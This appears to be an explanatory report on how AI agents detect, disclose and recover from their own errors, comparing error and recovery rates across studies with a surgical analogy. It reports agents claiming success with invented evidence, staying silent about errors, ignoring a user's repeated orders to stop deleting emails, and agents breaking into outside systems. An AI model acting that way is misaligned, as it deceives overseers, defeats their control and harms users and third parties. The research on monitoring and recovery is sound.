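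*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, lists payments, messages and deletions as irreversible. That is a safe default, but whether a deletion can be reversed depends on preparation. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends logs of every operation, data stores that keep old versions, and read-only backups. PocketOS's agent could not have erased a read-only backup. There has been little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back, and even fewer offered ways to reverse effects in the outside world.

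Restoring even a good backup can erase later work. If an agent spoils a shared document at nine and a colleague adds two pages at ten, restoring the version from before the error also removes the colleague's pages. In their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a whole file erased later changes, while a merge could keep them if the two people had edited separate paragraphs.

**A checker who doesn't share the mistake.** Mrs C's resident did not share her surgeon's assumption about what neck surgery could affect, but an agent that checks its own work still has the assumptions it started with. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that had to set up a shared folder. When a missing program caused an error message, the agent took this to mean that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. It then carefully checked the access rules on that folder, which were correct,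 but this check could not reveal that the folder was in the wrong place.

Suppose a company adds a second checker that also notices 60% of errors. If the two miss errors independently, together they notice 84%, and the modeled rate of harm falls from 6.6% to 5.3%. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the rate stays at 6.6%. A second checker that uses a different AI model may still miss the same errors as the first if both received the same misleading instructions.

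Catching an agent's error reduces harm only if someone can act on it. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent start to delete her emails in bulk. She noticed at once and told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to shut it down, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

Some systems move too fast for a person to respond to errors in time. The American public telephone network has achieved 99.999% availability, the best in practice, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Fox, in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, notes that no system can reach this level if people must take part in every operational decision. An agent in such a system needs an automatic response to errors, such as suspending its own access, and a person to deal with the rest later.

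### An error without a pulse

A bowel leak often raises the patient's pulse, whether or not anyone suspects a complication. An agent's error may produce no comparable sign.

In another of Zhao and colleagues' cases, an agent failed to enter a project folder but got no error message. It assumed it had succeeded and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message came 17 steps after the run had become unrecoverable. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls a failure silent when an unsuccessful run ends on a correct step, so the final state shows no sign of what went wrong. Agents are worse at catching faults that come without an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they missed such faults in 41% of trials.

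Such errors can spread to many applications. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and let everyone else in. More than 170 applications went into use with the fault, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

A principal can build some substitutes for vital signs like a pulse. An agent that moves records between two databases can count them before and after, and one that pays invoices can compare each day's total with the usual amount. But somebody has to think of these measurements in advance, and each one reveals only certain kinds of error. For example, a payment to the wrong supplier for the right amount leaves the daily total unchanged. For agents, d may therefore be the weakest of the three steps and the hardest to improve.

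### When asking is worth the cost

Every escalation takes somebody's time. Let p be the chance that something has gone wrong, L the loss if nobody acts, and c the cost of asking a person. Without asking, the expected loss is p × L. Asking costs c and reduces the expected loss to p × L × (1 − r). An agent should therefore escalate when:

p × L × r > c

If asking costs $5 in staff time, the possible loss is $2,000 and r is 0.8, the agent should ask whenever p is above 5 ÷ 1,600, or about 0.3%. If the possible loss is only $20, it should ask only above 31%. This is one reason to distrust any single threshold. *AI in Long-Term Care* also rejects a universal threshold, and recommends basing the response on urgency, uncertainty, how reversible the consequences are, and how many staff are actually available.

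Timing changes the answer because it changes r. Before an agent sends a file of customer data, a person can refuse, so r is close to 1 if they read the request properly. A minute after the agent has sent it, r may be 0.1, and asking the person then has about a tenth of the expected benefit. The agent therefore has to ask before it takes an irreversible action. Whether that counts as prevention or rescue is partly a matter of definition, as it was in PORSCH.

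A threshold of 0.3% also means that about 319 out of 320 borderline alarms will be false. One false alarm costs $5, but a reviewer who has seen 300 of them may approve the next alarm without reading it, which lowers r for every later case. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs through their approval rules and counted 1,904 requests for permission, or about 1.6 per run. At $5 each, the requests cost $7.87 per run. With the same r as above, they would pay for themselves only if they caught a $2,000 error in at least one run in about 200. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people it is meant to help.

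The probability of an error, p, is the hardest quantity to estimate. An agent's stated confidence may not help much. In tests of healthcare agents, *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence did not reliably correct wrong decisions about what to do. If an agent puts the chance of an error at 0.1% when it is really 2%, it will not ask, which saves $5 but fails to prevent an expected loss of $32.

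## How well AI agents notice their errors and ask for help

Since 2025, researchers have tested how well AI agents notice, escalate and respond to errors, mostly in simulated environments. They have studied noticing the most, and few of their experiments include a person the agent could ask for help.

### How an early error spreads

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a simple formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the longest task it can finish without error half the time has about this many steps:

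H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, an agent has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. An agent with 99% accuracy could also reach 138 steps by immediately repairing half of its errors, because only 0.5% of its steps would then remain wrong.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, report that the length of task that the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute this mainly to models becoming more reliable, adapting better to mistakes, reasoning better and using tools better. Adapting to mistakes is recovery, but the doubling time doesn't show how much it contributed, so we can't tell from longer tasks alone whether agents make fewer errors or repair more of them.

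The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as new words arrived. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers then altered the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more new errors the models made at the hundredth turn, and larger models were just as vulnerable as smaller ones. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, apparently because they did not refer back to those answers. That approach works for a sum, but an agent editing a large program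 has to build on its earlier work.

In multi-agent systems, an error can pass through several stages before it causes a visible problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded stages between the original fault and the first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one set of runs, the median delay before an error surfaced was 5 steps for invented facts and 8.5 steps for misread observations.

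The error that decides the outcome usually comes early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that it came a median of 28% of the way through 47 failed coding runs. Zhao and colleagues found a similar figure in 1,184 failed runs, where the median length was 27 steps and the median decisive error came at step 7. In 39% of these runs, as far as the researchers could tell, recovery became impossible before the agent took another step, but in 20% the agent had more than ten further steps in which to recover. Faster help could make a difference in the second group but hardly any in the first.

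Many errors do no lasting damage. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that research questions online. The most common type, gaps in the evidence, was less closely linked to failure than rarer errors such as skipping a check. A count of errors can therefore mislead in the same way as a count of surgical complications that includes many mild ones.

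### Whether agents notice

An agent that checks its own work has to recognize mistakes it has just made. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models find this harder than recognizing someone else's. The test placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

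If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 28 of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-source models that answer without reasoning first. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

These models could correct the errors but often didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the usual training examples, which rarely show a mistake being corrected. Several models that reason before answering tend to produce a word like "Wait" unprompted when they come across their own error, so newer agents probably have a smaller blind spot.

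The effect was also much weaker for mistakes that arose naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known how to correct the rest. A fresh copy of the same model reviewing an agent's work should therefore catch some extra errors, but probably not most of them.

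A separate monitor can also notice failures too late. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 coding runs and asked whether each run was already beyond recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that were beyond recovery. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before recovery became impossible. Without the task's requirements, it caught only 18.2%, because some actions are wrong only because they conflict with what the user asked for. A company that uses a human or AI reviewer should therefore show them the original request as well as the agent's work.

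Reviewers can miss the problem even after a run has failed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, several judges looked for the first mistake in 47 failed coding runs, though not every judge necessarily labelled all of them. OpenAI's o3 found no mistake in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11 and a human annotator in 7. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found no mistake in only one run. This is a clear improvement, but judges may still name the wrong mistake.

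Agents do better when the next screen shows that something has gone wrong. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs, and found 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents repaired without help. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake on the next step and later reopened the airline's site. When agents visibly noticed an error and then repaired it, they usually noticed it after about one step. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent showed no separate sign of noticing and resolved the problem while carrying on with the task.

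Agents don't always respond to visible signs of error. Zhao and colleagues found error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of failed runs. This resembles the finding that hospitals have similar complication rates but different rescue rates. However, part of the difference arises because agents in failed runs had a median of one step after the decisive error in which to respond, while agents in successful runs had the whole run.

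Delay also makes an error harder to diagnose. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, agents resumed their own failed runs up to 25 steps after the original mistake, with no warning that anything was wrong. Even with three attempts, the best result, from GPT-5.5, was 25.5%. Once the screenshot of the original mistake was no longer in the part of the record the model could read, the agent had to work out the cause from its later effects.

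### Whether they tell anyone

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) studied something close to escalation. The researchers collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error, restored each one exactly and let different models continue from it. Some of the tasks involved a simulated customer. In one of these, an agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the system had returned a success message.

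Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the error in 74% of runs. None of the other 11 models did so in more than 6% of runs, even when the researchers had told them that there was an error or where it was. A junior doctor may stay silent for fear of a senior's criticism, but that does not explain the models' silence. Dokme and colleagues suggest that information in the record does not by itself change what a model does next.

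Agents sometimes disclosed an error without repairing it. Once the researchers supplied a repair plan, six models told the customer about the error in more than 60% of runs. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, acknowledged the error in 61% of runs but never corrected it. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and several were small, so the result for GPT-6.1 Sol is a better guide to the strongest current agents. An AI judge decided whether the agent had acknowledged the error, and no human checked that measure.

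Recovery took more model calls when the agent asked permission first. When GPT-6.1 Sol had only the location of the error, it recovered fully 11 times, and in nine of those it made the repair before telling the customer. With a repair plan that instructed it to explain the error and ask first, it recovered fully 13 times, but those recoveries took a median of 15 model calls instead of 11. The extra calls seem hard to justify when the repair only restores what the customer had before, but they make more sense when the repair could itself do damage.

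In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and invented evidence to support the claim. Most of this fabrication (84%) began at or after the point where recovery became impossible, so it usually concealed the failure rather than causing it. The table shows what agents mainly did after that point.

| Main behaviour once recovery was impossible | Share of failed runs |
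|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% |
| Stopped soon afterwards or admitted failure | 18% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% |
| Claimed success with invented evidence | 15% |

The 15% is lower than the 26% because some agents also fabricated evidence while mainly doing something else. The benchmark gave these 2025 models credit only for a correct final result, so they got none for admitting failure. Fabrication may be less common where a person reads the report and values an honest answer. But a false claim of success gives people a reason to stop looking for a problem, as does a scan that misses a leak after surgery.

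An agent's report that it finished a task can be true even though an error remains. In one of the SecondChance environments, which imitates a set of personal apps, agents completed the task in 84 runs but left the original error in place in 40 of them. In some of those 40 runs, a duplicate payment remained.

A company could instead use a separate program to decide when to call a person. Duan and colleagues built one that predicts, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it alone. The program can fail to call for help when the agent needs it, or call unnecessarily.

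| Agent's model | Errors the agent did not repair, missed by the program | Calls for help that proved unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 29% |

The results would probably be worse in practice, because the program started with errors that annotators had already found, and a working monitor would also have to detect them. Duan and colleagues did not test whether help would have saved the tasks. Neither their figures nor those from SecondChance show how often agents themselves ask needless questions, so it is unclear whether an agent that discloses more errors also interrupts people needlessly more often.

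### Whether help works

SecondChance gave the models four levels of help with the same errors. A full recovery required the agent to correct the error, leave everything else intact and finish the task. In tasks with a customer, the agent also had to be honest about the error and follow the company's rules.

| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol, error corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol, full recovery | All 12 models, error corrected | All 12 models, full recovery |
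|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that there was an error | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| The location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

Warning agents of an error made almost no difference, and telling them where it was helped little. Telling them how to fix it helped much more. This fits the contrast between PORSCH, which specified the treatment and reduced deaths, and the hospital trials that mainly raised an alarm. But the instructions came from researchers who had studied each error in advance, whereas a busy human reviewer would often have to work out the fix first.

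The 2% is far lower than the result from Duan and colleagues, whose agents repaired 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The gap comes largely from what each study counted, as it does with failure-to-rescue rates. Duan and colleagues included slips that the agent could see and reverse on the next screen, while Dokme and colleagues chose errors that had changed a stored record, often with no sign of trouble. For 72 of the 129 errors in the Dokme study, a fix was either impossible or unknown.

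When Dokme and colleagues looked only at errors with a known fix, the best model fully recovered in 54% of runs with a plan, in two of the three environments. They also followed 30 runs in detail to see when a fix stopped being possible. In nine, the mistaken action itself made correction impossible, so only prevention could have helped. In 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run.

In another of the environments, agents corrected the error with the help of a plan in 84 runs, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. Someone who helps an agent correct an error therefore needs to check the result again when the task is finished.

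How an agent tries to recover also matters. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, agents succeeded more often when they looked up the correct value or broke the problem into smaller steps, and failed more often when they repeated the same action. This pattern could partly reflect ability, since the weaker models tended to repeat themselves. Agents also recovered from more errors when they had the software's documentation, which raised recovery from errors in the values they entered by 21.3 percentage points.

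Good system design can make it safer for agents to retry an action. *UndoBench* (2026) tests what agents do when an action succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. An agent that retries might pay the same bill twice. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks when there was no such fault. When there was, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could normally complete. Simple retrying led to recovery in 42.8% of those cases, and a system in which repeating a request has no further effect raised that to 53.5%.

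Recovery tools have a poor record in public reports of real use. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, graded 50 systems for running AI agents and found 128 reports of people using their recovery features. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Resuming from a saved checkpoint fully worked in one of 27 reports, and rolling back changes in one of 15. These figures surely understate how often recovery works, because people have little reason to report a success. Still, none of the 26 coding tools in the review offered a way to compensate for effects outside the tool, such as a message already sent.

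Intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares runs continued from the same point with and without a recovery attempt. It counts a rescue when the attempt turns failure into success, and harm when it turns success into failure. If an intervention rescues 12 of 100 runs and harms 7, the net gain is 5 runs. The risk of harm is a reason to wait briefly before intervening when an error is easy to reverse, since agents may fix it themselves. In Duan's study, the repairs that agents made without help took a median of two or three steps.

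Delays hurt an agent's performance when events continue in the meantime. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, normally pausing the game while the model chose its next action. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on the three-dimensional tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. It dropped to zero on tasks that involved following, intercepting or escaping from someone. Most tests of agents also pause the environment, so they may overstate how well agents recover from errors when the situation keeps changing.

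Two incidents in 2026 illustrate how long people can take to respond outside a test. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended. The other incident involved access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

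The delays came at different steps. OpenAI took a week to recognize its own agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and by then the victim had already made it public. In the Medicare case, the delay was in escalation, and the government found out at least ten days after OpenAI did. The dates don't show whether the people responsible were overloaded, absent or still investigating.

### Error rates and recovery rates side by side

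None of these studies tests the surgical claim on agents. Such a test would give many agents the same tasks, measure how often each one makes errors and how often someone repairs them, and calculate which of the two rates accounts for more of the difference in harm. SecondChance and UndoBench set the errors in advance, so they measure only recovery. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares just two agents, which recovered from 36% and 31% of their departures from a human's solution and completed 38.4% and 36.3% of their tasks.

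Duan and colleagues counted both errors and repairs for three models on nearly the same set of desktop tasks. The last column of the table multiplies the number of errors per run by the share the agent did not repair.

| | Runs | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
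| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many errors unrepaired as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the same calculation used for the hospitals, fewer errors account for 58% of the gap and better recovery for 42%. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired, because it made fewer errors overall.

The game tasks allow a similar comparison of six models. Chen and colleagues looked for the first error in each of 150 runs per model and checked whether the agent was making progress again within ten decisions. They published the recovery rates, but they gave each model's error rate only in a chart. The counts below are whole numbers that match all the published recovery percentages and totals.

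| | Runs with a first error, of 150 | Recovered within ten decisions | Unrecovered first errors, share of all runs | Average task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 65.7% | 15.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71 | 49.3% | 24.0% | 66.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96 | 24.0% | 48.7% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 22.2% | 51.3% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 111 | 21.6% | 58.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 121 | 25.6% | 60.0% | 24.2% |

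The two GPT models made fewer errors than the other four models and recovered from a larger share of them. Better recovery accounts for about 57% of the gap in unrecovered errors between the two groups, and fewer errors for 43%. In the 2009 hospital studies, complication rates accounted for only 11% to 18% of the corresponding gap in deaths. On this limited evidence, error rates vary much more among agents than complication rates do among hospitals. This is plausible because hospitals employ staff with similar qualifications, while these models vary greatly in ability.

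Every model attempted the same tasks, so this comparison avoids the main difficulty of comparing hospitals. But the GPT models made relatively few errors of perception, such as misreading the map, and agents seldom recovered from those. If both groups had made the same mix of errors, the difference in recovery would have been about a quarter smaller, though this estimate is rough because the GPT models made so few errors of some types.

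GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol look more like two hospitals with similar complication rates but different rescue rates. They made errors in almost the same number of runs, but Astra recovered from more of them, though chance could just about explain the difference. Even so, the two models completed almost the same share of tasks. An agent that recovers from its first error can still fail by making another. On average, Astra failed about 50 of 150 tasks, but in the runs that Chen and colleagues examined, there were only 23 first errors from which it did not recover. Roughly half of its failures must therefore have had another cause, much as many surgical deaths follow no recorded complication.

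Later errors matter because an agent may need to repair every error to complete its task. In Duan's study, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. If an agent makes three errors and has a 60% chance of repairing each, it will repair all three 22% of the time. Preventing one of them would raise that to 36%. Prevention therefore has an added benefit in long tasks, which a model with one error per task doesn't include.

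Both comparisons leave out escalation, because the agents had no person to ask for help and had to repair errors by themselves. They also count every unrepaired error equally, whether the agent clicked the wrong field or destroyed a file.
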